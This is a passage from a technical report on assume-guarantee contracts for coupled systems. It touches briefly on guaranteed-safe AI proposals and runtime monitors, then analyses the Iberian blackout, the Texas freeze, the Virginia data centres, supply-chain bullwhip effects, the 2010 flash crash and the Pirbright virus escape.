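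The traders' reaction exceeds this allowance because it adds 14 points when *x* is 10. Raising the allowance to 14 doesn't help, because that raises the limit on *x* to 17.5 percent, and at that level the traders hold back 24.5 points. As long as their reaction keeps growing with *x*, it exceeds any fixed allowance.

The proof works again if something else limits the traders' reaction. Traders can't hold back more gas than they have. If they have 30 points, an allowance of 30 is valid, but it limits *x* only to about 31 percent. If a regulation requires them to release any gas beyond 5 points, an allowance of 5 is enough, and *x* stays within 10. Overapproximation therefore covers an unlisted influence only if the influence's effect on the listed variables stays within a stated bound. Engineers can sometimes enforce such a bound without knowing the cause, just as a fuse limits a current whatever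 produced the surge.

In a reply below Ammann's post, a commenter who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds calls it absurd to claim that bounds can be both sound and informative. The 31 percent limit illustrates the objection, since it is sound but useless to engineers who need 10 percent. The objection doesn't always hold, because people can sometimes change the world to make a useful bound true, as the regulation shows. The commenter also complains that advocates describe well-understood closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. This complaint is stronger for connected domains, because each new connection brings in people and markets that the original model could leave out.

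Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps with assumptions someone has written down, but nobody had noticed that the gas model assumed a fixed price. Their other argument is that an AI itself needs accurate models to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't show that the people checking the AI would have those models, and the escalation between the two networks didn't require anyone to plan it.

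Runtime checks can detect an unlisted influence if it affects something the monitor measures. In the price example, when *y* reaches 7.4 in the second hour, both networks are still within their limits of 6 and 8. But *x* was only 2 in the hour before, so the declared bound allowed *y* to reach at most 4.6. A monitor that compares *y* with this bound raises the alarm one hour before *y* passes 8. A contract guarantees something only while its assumption holds, and the monitor checks whether it does. This answers the objection, made in the reply to Ammann, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

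The fallback also has to work when the model is wrong. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler backup could still bring the system back to safety. If engineers base that check on the declared gains, the calculation in the second hour gives a maximum *y* of 5.8 for the third, so the advanced controller keeps running. With the traders' reaction included, *y* can reach 10.7.

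## Electricity grids and the systems tied to them

Electricity grids already run on rules that resemble contracts. Anyone who connects a power plant has to accept a grid code, which sets out the conditions the plant must tolerate and the services it must provide. Under the European connection code of 2016, a new plant on the continental grid must be able to run indefinitely while the frequency is between 49 and 51 hertz, and for at least half an hour if it drops as low as 47.5. The frequency range is the plant's assumption, and staying connected is part of its guarantee. The grid operator has to keep frequency and voltage within range, which it can do only if enough plants stay connected and provide the required services. The dependence between plants and operator is therefore circular, like that between the grid and the gas network.

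### Spain's voltage rules as contracts

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A power line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

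The table below presents the Spanish rules of April 2025 as contracts for the 400-kilovolt network. Its sources are Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which describes the official report on that month's blackout, and *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, which used the investigators' interim report.

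| Party | May assume | Must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, coal, gas and hydro plants | voltage up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when the plant opened | stay connected, and adjust reactive power to hold a voltage target |
| Wind, solar and some other plants | the same | stay connected, and absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to output |
| Grid operator | plants do the above | voltage of at most 435 kV |

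The limits are compatible, but for some plants they leave no margin. The operator could let the voltage rise to 435 kilovolts, and these plants could disconnect at any higher voltage. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts. Circular proofs in continuous time usually include a small gap between two such limits.

The duty to hold a voltage target was also weaker than it looks. A plant complied if 75 percent of its five-minute readings in each hour met the target, so it could miss the target for 15 minutes of every hour. The Iberian grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, so a plant could have contributed nothing to voltage control throughout the collapse and still have complied.

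Wind and solar plants were not required to respond to voltage. They ran at a fixed *power factor*, which ties reactive power to output. At a power factor of 0.98, the strongest absorption EPRI mentions, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of power it generates. It doesn't absorb more when the voltage rises, and it absorbs less when its output falls, which raises the voltage further. EPRI calls this practice unusual for a grid with so many renewables, but workable if the operator secures enough voltage control elsewhere.

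### Proofs for small networks

Researchers have used contracts to prove properties of power networks, but mostly for small models. Monir and colleagues used a small direct-current network, which has no reactive power. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for network systems with Control Barrier Functions* demonstrates its method on a simulated power grid. When each part has only a few neighbours, the work of finding valid contracts grows linearly with the number of parts. The method can also handle the loss of a connection.

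Many models of grid frequency treat voltage as constant to simplify the equations. A proof from such a model could be correct and still not cover the Iberian blackout. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (Kundu, Geng and colleagues, 2019) comes closer. It computes separate control laws for the inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid, and certifies that voltages stay within limits while the microgrid settles after a disturbance. These inverters adjust reactive power as conditions change. Spain's rules kept wind and solar plants from doing this, so the proof wouldn't have applied there even if scaled up to a national grid.

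### Ninety seconds on 28 April 2025

At midday on 28 April 2025, wind and solar made up about 70 percent of Spain's generation, according to Bialek, and only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage, few of them in the south. One unit in the southwest had dropped out the evening before. After security assessments in the morning, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, decided that it did not need to replace the unit for the rest of the day, according to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. Digital Substation reports that the operators calculated the grid could still survive the loss of any single element.

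Two oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between regions or devices, then passed through the grid. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, reconnecting lines and reducing the flow of power from Spain to France, and the oscillations died down. But both measures left Spanish lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

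The times and quantities below come mainly from Power Magazine and the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), in which ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presents the official findings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | first oscillation, at 0.63 hertz, mainly within Iberia |
| 12:19–12:22 | second oscillation, at about 0.2 hertz, across the continent |
| from 12:32:00 | voltage rises as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
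| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | the direct-current link to France stops |

At a power factor of 0.98, losing the first 500 megawatts of generation would have removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. Every later disconnection removed more, so the voltage rose and pushed further plants past their trip settings. A small rise in voltage has little effect on how much a plant absorbs until it crosses the trip setting, when the plant disconnects and stops absorbing. In small-gain terms, a disturbance that used to shrink as it went round the loop now grew.

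The last defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls. It worked as designed, but customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, and disconnecting it further reduced the load on the lines. Bialek therefore counts load shedding among the causes of the final rise in voltage. More than 50 million people lost power. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's transmission grid at about four in the morning.

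### Broken duties, weak rules and early trips

Some generators broke their guarantees. The investigators found that several large conventional generators had met their reactive-power reference less than 75 percent of the time, below even the lenient standard in the rules. These generators had faced no financial penalty for falling short.

Other parties followed the rules. Renewable plants kept to their fixed power factor, operators followed the oscillation protocol, and load shedding followed its plan. Spain's reactors had to be switched manually. At 12:32 about 58 percent of their capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. None of this breached a contract in the table, but together it left the grid without enough capacity to hold the voltage down. The investigators' simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More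 spinning mass, which many commentators had called for, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

According to gruizlegal (2026), in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*, which reproduces part of the final report on the April 2025 blackout, Spain's voltage was above 440 kilovolts for 16 seconds. The incident scale counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds, so by that criterion Spain had no overvoltage incident, even though overvoltage caused its total blackout.

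The disconnections are harder to classify. Digital Substation counts at least ten that did not comply with the requirements. Some plants had set their protection below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly where a short delay would have let the peak pass. Agora Energiewende notes that conventional plants did this as well as renewable ones. Other settings met the rules but didn't suit the system. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes a passage reporting that some owners told investigators they had no fault records, so those trips can't be classified.

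The Granada transformer shows why it matters where voltage is measured. Gouverneur reports that the 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer's overvoltage protection acted, so the grid was well within its limit at the declared interface. EPRI thinks the voltage had probably become too high on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side. Transformers adjust their ratio to correct high voltage, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, and that day some voltages rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. The rules limited how high the voltage could go, but the transformer was also sensitive to how fast it rose.

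### A contract for lost absorption

Suppose each generating area had needed a contract of this form:

- Assumption: the voltage at the 400-kilovolt connection stays at or below 435 and rises by at most *r* kilovolts a minute.
- Guarantee: the area's absorption of reactive power falls by at most *q* megavars in any ten seconds.

The operator's matching contract would guarantee the limits on voltage and its rate of rise, as long as no area loses more than *q*. To prove the first contract for Granada, engineers would have had to find out where each relay measures the voltage and when the relay trips. To prove the second, the operator would have had to show that something could absorb the lost amount within seconds. The quotient would have specified this missing component, and manually switched reactors would not have met the specification.

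These contracts would also have had to include the price of electricity. EPRI found that on the morning of the blackout, renewable plants quickly cut their output when prices turned negative and raised it when prices recovered. Spain had no general limit on how fast plants could change their output. EPRI notes that on a grid where such plants control voltage, these swings are mainly a problem for balancing supply and demand. With the plants at a fixed power factor, the output swings caused by price changes also changed the voltage. This is a real case of the hidden coupling through prices that the gas trader example illustrated.

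Some of the necessary information was unavailable. Many renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties, and the equipment that tripped was in those substations. Rooftop solar systems also switched off as the voltage rose, but the local network companies couldn't see their output. pv magazine reports that investigators had to rely on figures volunteered by two inverter manufacturers. An accurate contract for these systems would have needed a large allowance for uncertainty, and the operator might then have found that it couldn't meet its own contract.

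There was a warning six days before the blackout, when the plants' assumption about voltage failed. EPRI reports that on the evening of 22 April, the voltage in southwest Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts in places, and protection systems disconnected some of the companies on the grid.

Spain has since changed the contract for renewables. Red Eléctrica had asked for new voltage rules in 2020, and the regulator approved them two months after the blackout (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Plants that pass a test can now adjust reactive power to follow a voltage target, which turns the harmful feedback into a corrective one. By the end of October 2026, 15 gigawatts had qualified, or 46 percent of eligible capacity (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). In January 2026, the regulator made temporary measures against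 abrupt voltage changes permanent (Lardizabal, 2026, *Spain introduces new “Anti-Blackout” grid rules, reshaping the outlook for renewables*).

Legal blame is still undecided, and the European investigators had no mandate to assign it. The Spanish regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Its first proposed fines, in December 2026, are for minor infringements and can't exceed €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). Fines can help enforce companies' existing duties but don't identify missing ones.

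### Gas and power in Texas

The report's running example had a real counterpart in February 2021, when extreme cold hit Texas and its neighbours. Staff of the US energy regulator FERC, the reliability organisation NERC and its regional bodies investigated and published *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* that November. Across the region, 1,045 generating units had outages, reduced output or failed starts. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, at one point had to cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand, roughly a quarter of what customers would have used. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for days.

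ERCOT came close to losing the whole grid. The normal frequency is 60 hertz, and plants could disconnect if it stayed below 59.4 for nine minutes, so the assumption that they would stay connected had a time limit. The frequency stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes, and the operator cut off more customers to restore it before the limit ran out.

The gas and electricity networks each disrupted the other. Fuel problems, mostly shortages of gas, caused 31 percent of the generating failures. Power losses at wells and other gas facilities caused about 21 percent of the fall in gas production. Some of these losses came from fallen power lines and others from the deliberate blackouts. Most of the gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers whom electricity network companies avoid cutting off.

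This would not have been visible from the two numbers *x* and *y*. If *x* is the average electricity shortfall across the state, an *x* of 25 percent can mean that every compressor gets three quarters of its power, that a quarter of them get none, or that the operator cuts off only homes and spares every compressor. These cases affect gas supply very differently. The gas network's contract therefore needed an assumption about power at particular facilities, and the grid's contract needed a guarantee not to cut them off. Writing either one required knowing which local power line fed each well, compressor and processing plant.

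That pair of contracts would have exposed the loop but wouldn't have prevented most of the damage, because cold affected both networks directly. Frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the generating failures, and freezing and bad weather caused 43 percent of the fall in gas production. In the earlier bounds, the constants 2 and 3 represent disturbances from outside the pair, including cold. In Texas these were so large that the grid would have run short even with both gains at zero.

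The contracts for individual plants were also unreliable. Of the units that failed because of freezing, 81 percent failed at temperatures above the minimum their owners said they were designed for.

In June 2021, Texas passed a law that requires power plants to prepare for extreme weather, along with gas facilities that regulators designate as critical. The law also ordered a map of the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities. This map supplies the information needed to write the missing contracts.

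### Data centres in Virginia

Customers can also endanger a grid by disconnecting from it. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a NERC incident review from January 2025, describes an example in northern Virginia. At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic controls disconnected it, then tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. Each attempt caused a new fault, for a total of six faults in 82 seconds. The protection worked properly and ended each fault within 66 milliseconds.

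About 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand then dropped off the grid. The data centres' own equipment, not a grid operator, had switched them to backup power. The sudden loss of demand left the grid with a surplus. Frequency and voltage rose, though not dangerously, and operators switched off equipment that had been supporting the voltage. The data centres later had to reconnect by hand.

A data centre's power supply can usually ride through a short dip in voltage on its batteries. But NERC found that some systems count the dips, and after three within a minute they switch to backup power and stay on it. The assumption in their contract is therefore about a pattern of events, as it is for the laboratory with battery-backed fans.

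The conflict follows from the settings alone, so an engineer with both sets could have found it on paper before the arrester failed. If the six dips occurred at times *t*₁ to *t*₆, the gaps from *t*₁ to *t*₃ and from *t*₄ to *t*₆ don't overlap. They add up to at most 82 seconds, so one of them must be 41 seconds or less. Three dips therefore fell within a minute, whatever the exact timing.

The utility knew how its line would reconnect, and the customers or their suppliers knew how the power supplies counted voltage dips. Neither side had a reason to ask the other. A grid contract would also have had to add up all the data centres with similar settings, because one centre disconnecting is harmless. The useful guarantee would be that, after any sequence of dips the line protection can cause, no more than a set number of megawatts disconnects at once across the whole area. In September 2025,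 NERC issued recommendations on how grid companies should study, connect and operate such large loads.

### A model of cascades between two networks

The best-known theory of such events comes from statistical physics. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other. For example, a power station and a communications hub might depend on each other. Some nodes fail at random, and their partners fail with them. These failures cut other nodes off from the main connected part of their network, so those nodes and their partners fail too. The cascade continues until every remaining node has both a working partner and a connection to the main part.

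For two large random networks with an average of *k* links per node, let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure. The fraction μ that still works at the end satisfies

μ = *p*(1 − e^(−*k*μ))².

The term in brackets is the chance that a node is connected to the main working part of its network. It is squared because both partners need such a connection, whereas in a single network it appears only once. This difference makes the coupled pair fail earlier and abruptly. With *k* = 4, the main connected part of a single network shrinks gradually, disappearing when 75 percent of the nodes have failed. The coupled pair collapses when about 39 percent fail, and the share of nodes still working drops at that point from 31 percent to zero.

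The equation always has the solution μ = 0, where nothing works in either network. Each node's failure then has a valid reason, just as both networks could fail without breaking a contract in the earlier table of four cases. In the model, a pair of networks can look fairly healthy shortly before a small extra loss makes both fail completely.

This model is a poor guide to particular grids, though. It gives each node exactly one partner and no backup, and it assumes that a node works whenever it is connected to the main part of the network. Electricity follows physical laws that connectivity doesn't capture. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures of connectivity with simulated blackouts in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and found only a mild correlation for individual failures.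 *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) modelled the flow of power and let the communications network help to control it. More coupling then made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case.

Buldyrev and colleagues used the 2003 Italian blackout as their motivating example, describing failures that passed between power stations and the communications network. Bialek lists the same blackout among those caused by cascading line trips, a mechanism within the grid.

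The model would capture little of the Iberian blackout. The plants near Granada and Badajoz disconnected while the main grid was still in one piece, and none of them had lost a partner. Reconnecting lines can only help in the model, but in Iberia it had raised the voltage. The data centres in Virginia also disconnected from a grid that was still in one piece and could supply them.

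## Supply chains, markets and laboratories

In a power grid, physics carries a disturbance from one component to the next. In a supply chain, disturbances travel mostly as orders, and each firm decides how much to order. Suppose a pharmacy chain sells about 100 boxes of a medicine a week and buys them from a wholesaler, which buys them from a factory. Two of the contracts might be:

- Pharmacy: weekly orders stay between 82 and 118 boxes, as long as customers buy between 90 and 110 and deliveries arrive on time.
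- Wholesaler: deliveries arrive on time, as long as weekly orders stay between 82 and 118.

These contracts depend on each other, like those of the grid and the gas network. The pharmacy's orders also vary more than its sales, which is hard to avoid even with a sensible ordering rule.

### Why orders vary more than sales

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more. They called this the *bullwhip effect*. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues derive its size for a shop that uses a common ordering rule. At the end of each week, the shop forecasts weekly demand as its average weekly sales over the last *p* weeks. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods already on order, up to *L* times the forecast, where *L* is the delivery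 time in weeks plus one.

Each order therefore equals the week's sales plus any change in the target. Suppose *p* is 5, *L* is 2, and the pharmacy sells 110 boxes in one week and 100 in every other week. The busy week raises the forecast by 2 and the target by 4, so the pharmacy orders 114. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the pharmacy orders 96.

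If *D*ₙ is the sales in week *n* and *q*ₙ the order at the end of that week, the rule gives

*q*ₙ = (1 + *L*/*p*)*D*ₙ − (*L*/*p*)*D*ₙ₋ₚ.

When sales in different weeks are independent and equally variable, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

For the pharmacy this is 2.12, so its orders have more than twice the variance of its sales.

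The formula is exact for this rule, but it is only a lower bound for the many shops that also keep a safety stock and adjust it as their estimate of the variability changes. For normally distributed demand and a safety margin of two standard deviations, Simchi-Levi's stricter bound, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, is 2.44. Amplification is smaller if busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. With a correlation of 0.9 between one week and the next, the lower bound falls to 1.46. Chen and colleagues also assume a fixed delivery time and, because the rule sometimes produces a negative order, free returns. In their simulations, the assumption about returns made little difference.

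The ratio also depends on the forecasting method. If the pharmacy switched to *exponential smoothing*, a common alternative that gives recent weeks more weight, and its forecasts stayed equally accurate, the ratio would rise from 2.12 to 2.87. A new forecasting program could therefore break the pharmacy's guarantee even if sales, delivery times and forecast accuracy stayed the same. The wholesaler would have no warning, because orders don't show how the pharmacy made its forecast.

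### Three firms with the same sensible rule

Suppose the wholesaler and the factory use the same rule with the same values of *L* and *p*. Chen and colleagues show that if each firm sees only the orders it receives, the product of the single-firm variance ratios is a lower bound on the ratio for the whole chain. If the pharmacy shares its sales data and every firm forecasts from them, the single-firm formula applies at each stage, with *L* replaced by the sum of the *L*s up to that stage.

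The table compares the two cases. The ranges are the widest possible when the pharmacy's sales stay between 90 and 110.

| Orders placed by | Range if firms see only orders | Range if they share sales data | Variance ratio if firms see only orders | Variance ratio if they share sales data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 82–118 | 82–118 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 68–132 | 74–126 | at least 4.5 | 3.9 |
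| Factory | 42–158 | 66–134 | at least 9.5 | 6.3 |

For this rule, the exact ratios without sharing are 5.1 for the wholesaler and 13.5 for the factory. They exceed the bound because the pharmacy's orders, unlike its sales, are not independent from week to week. The largest deviation from 100 grows by a factor of 1.8 at each stage without sharing, and by 8 boxes at each stage with it. Sharing data therefore slows the amplification but doesn't stop it, even when every firm uses the same forecast and rule.

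The pharmacy's orders affect the wholesaler's deliveries, which in turn affect the pharmacy's later orders. Suppose the wholesaler can ship only 110 boxes a week, so its contract is false for orders near 118. After a late delivery, the pharmacy raises *L* from 2 to 3 as a precaution. Its target rises from about 200 boxes to about 300, so it orders about 200 boxes that week, far more than the wholesaler's contract covers. The ordinary swings in its orders also grow, from 1.8 to 2.2 times the swings in sales.

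The pharmacy could reduce the amplification by averaging demand over 20 weeks instead of 5. Its orders would then stay between 88 and 112, and the variance ratio would be 1.22. But after a lasting change in demand, the forecast would take 20 weeks to catch up fully. A fixed target would cause no amplification, though it would eventually be wrong.

Real firms usually amplify swings in demand less than this example suggests. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 4,689 listed US companies between 1974 and 2008. In about two-thirds of them, purchases varied more than sales. The average amplification was 15.8 percent of total demand variability, and the median was 6.7 percent. Quarterly figures for whole companies probably hide many of the swings in individual products. Still, about a third of the firms didn't amplify at all, so engineers would need to measure each firm's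 gain rather than take it from the formula.

### Neighbours who respond to the promise

Shortages cause another kind of amplification. Suppose a factory has 100 boxes, two shops want 60 each, and the factory promises to share the boxes in proportion to the orders. If both shops order 60, each gets 50. If the first shop orders 90 and the second orders 60, the first gets the 60 it wants and the second gets only 40. The second shop then has a reason to order more too. If excess orders cost nothing, neither shop ever has a reason to stop raising its order.

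So the factory's promise changed the orders it received, an effect that contract theory doesn't allow for. Let *E*(G) be the set of actions the neighbours might take once they know the guarantee G. A contract with assumption A is useful only if *E*(G) ⊆ A, and to check this, engineers need to know what the neighbours want as well as what they can do.

Replacing a contract with a refinement also becomes unsafe, because neighbours may respond to the stronger guarantee by doing things that the old assumption excluded. For example, a stock exchange might protect investors by promising to cancel trades at absurd prices. If a trader buys shares during a crash and sells a matching position elsewhere, the exchange could then cancel the purchase and leave the trader with only the sale. A trader who doesn't know which prices the exchange will consider absurd is safest not buying, which makes the crash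 worse.

Market participants also act on what they expect others to do. Buying is fairly safe when everyone expects buyers to stay, so they stay, but if everyone expects them to leave, leaving is sensible and the market empties. A delay doesn't help here as it did with the grid and the gas network, where an hour's delay ruled out a similar joint failure. Traders can leave because they expect a failure, even if none has happened, and most of them have never promised to stay.

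If engineers made the assumption broad enough to cover everything the other traders might do, it would include the case in which nobody buys, where no seller can guarantee a price.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The contract for a program that sells a large holding could assume that other traders keep buying near the current price, and guarantee that the program sells without moving the price much and keeps its sales at 9 percent of what the market traded in the previous minute. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program with this 9 percent target to sell 75,000 futures on a US share index. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, the CFTC, values them at over $4 billion. He recounts that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

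Compliance Week reported that markets fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then quickly recovered. The Dow Jones share index lost nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) records that staff of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulates US share trading, published their final findings in September 2010.

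According to the findings, the 9 percent target didn't slow the program down because it took no account of price or time. High-frequency traders, automated firms that hold what they buy only briefly, bought many of the futures and then sold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 futures, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had arrived.

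A small model shows the feedback. Suppose other business accounts for *v* trades a minute, and traders resell each future from the program *k* times within the minute. If the program sells *s*ₙ futures in minute *n*, then

*s*ₙ₊₁ = 0.09(*v* + (1 + *k*)*s*ₙ).

The gain around the loop is 0.09(1 + *k*). With *v* at 10,000 and no resales, the program settles at about 990 sales a minute. With five resales, it settles at about 1,960. With eleven, the gain is 1.08, and sales grow by at least 8 percent a minute until the program has sold everything. The program's code is the same in all three cases, and *k* depends only on the other traders. A verifier could have proved that the program followed its 9 percent rule, and the proof would have remained correct throughout the crash.

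The seller also had too many neighbours to agree on assumptions with. About 250 firms traded the same future between two and three o'clock, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, then spread the disruption to other trading venues within minutes, according to Chilton. As participants withdrew, some securities traded at absurd prices, according to the findings summarised in Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*. Many firms with a formal duty to quote prices at all times had met it by offering to buy at one cent, far from any price at which they expected to trade. During the crash, these were the best offers available for some sell orders. The duty was enforceable, but it guaranteed almost nothing until regulators banned such quotes later that year.

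People still disagree about the cause. CME, the exchange that ran the futures market, objected at once that the seller's orders were an ordinary hedge and that the program had sold more than half of its futures while prices were recovering. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later studied the transaction records and found that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, and said that these orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year, but people dispute how much his orders affected the market that day.

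Each explanation suggests a different contract. If the program's speed was to blame, the seller's guarantee should have included a price limit. If the main problem was that buyers left, some of them should have been required to stay. If false orders misled the market, the list of orders on offer, a declared interface variable, was unreliable. The regulators had far better records than engineers would have when writing a contract in advance, but still couldn't determine from them which contract was needed.

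### The drains at Pirbright

A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses comes much closer to a closed domain. Its contract might guarantee that no live virus escapes as long as the power stays on, the air system works, and whoever runs the drains and waste treatment maintains them. Fans keep the air pressure inside below the pressure outside, so that air leaks in rather than out, but a power failure can stop the fans. Merial Animal Health, a vaccine manufacturer at Pirbright in southern England, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had a procedure for closing its factory if the pressure dropped, but the assumption that failed at Pirbright was the one about the drains.

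In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious disease of livestock, broke out on a farm near the site. The UK Government reported that the outbreak reached eight premises, and early estimates put its cost at over £100 million. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) concluded there was very little doubt that the virus came from Pirbright, the site Merial shared with the Institute for Animal Health (IAH), a research laboratory. The virus most likely escaped through leaking drains. Investigators found no faults in either facility's air system that could explain the escape.

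The exact origin remains uncertain because both organisations were using nearly the same strain. The virus from the farm differed from Merial's at five genetic positions and from IAH's at six, too small a difference to identify the source. Spratt considered Merial's waste the most likely source because the quantities involved were far larger, but nobody had direct evidence of live virus in the pipes or the soil.

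The two organisations relied on each other. Merial treated its liquid waste with citric acid, then pumped it through pipes across IAH's land to a final treatment plant that IAH operated. Merial needed IAH's pipes to hold the waste and IAH's plant to kill any remaining virus. IAH relied on Merial to send almost no live virus. IAH's director told the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills (*Minutes of Evidence*, 2008) that its risk assessment had put the amount of live virus entering Merial's drains at close to zero.

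Written as contracts, these arrangements don't fit together:

| Party | Needed from the other | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| Merial | sealed pipes and an effective final treatment | treated waste that probably still contained live virus |
| IAH | waste with almost no live virus | final treatment, but pipes that probably leaked |

Neither guarantee implied the other party's assumption, so a composition check on paper would have failed. Fixing either mismatch might have been enough. The leaks would have mattered much less if Merial had sterilised its waste, and with sealed pipes the final treatment could have dealt with the live virus.

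One reason for the mismatch was scale. IAH worked with small amounts of virus, so chemical disinfection should have left very little. Merial grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres, and its site director estimated that perhaps a tenth remained in the debris after processing. Spratt calculated that even if citric acid had destroyed 99.99 percent of that, two batches would have sent about a billion infectious units into the drains. Nobody had tested how well the acid worked on this semi-solid waste. A contract promising a percentage reduction would have been misleading here, because the assumption that mattered to IAH was about how much virus remained.

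Any plausible interface would have omitted other influences. Merial's pumps could fill a manhole faster than the pipes emptied it, so the rate of flow mattered as well as the virus in it. Heavy rain in July may have brought contaminated water to the surface. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (2007), concluded in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* that building work near the drains had probably contaminated lorries with soil, and that some of these lorries then drove past the first infected farm. Sealed pipes would have made both the rain and the lorries irrelevant.

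### Why nobody compared the promises

Several people knew about part of the problem. Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus entered the drains, but IAH's biological safety officer didn't know that Merial thought so. IAH, Merial and Defra, the ministry that licensed both facilities, had discussed replacing the old pipes since 2003, but nobody had funded the work.

The licences added to the confusion. Merial's licence required chemical treatment to leave the virus "no longer infectious", which would have met IAH's assumption. But in 2004 Defra wrote to Merial that it still regarded the treated waste as potentially contaminated and required it to stay contained until it reached IAH's plant. The HSE found that Merial had complied with its duty to treat the waste before sending it on, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007).

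The BBSRC, a public research funder, owned the site. Its representative told the Select Committee that the licences had been confidential, and that the BBSRC had made the "erroneous assumption" that Merial inactivated its virus as IAH did. The BBSRC's lease prohibited the release of noxious substances into the drains, so Merial was formally already under an obligation that would have protected IAH. The BBSRC had relied on the regulator to keep live virus out of the drains.

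Iain Anderson's *Foot and Mouth Review 2007* reports, however, that the regulator's official had known live virus was probably in the drains and had trusted the final treatment to kill it. The official had also held joint meetings to improve communication between the two organisations. But nobody had formally assessed how much risk the poor communication added, or looked at all the site's risks together.

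Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, found it unclear who was ultimately responsible for the safety of the whole site. The penalties were also badly matched to the danger. The maximum fine for breaking a licence was £5,000. Defra could withdraw a licence, but it depended on IAH for research and for diagnosing animal disease, so it had a strong interest in keeping the laboratory open. Defra responded to its concerns about IAH's safety by issuing shorter licences. Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator would at least have checked that the drains worked. According to the *Sixth Report* of the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, Defra officials later denied that regulation had caused the release and said that the site's managers were responsible for safety.

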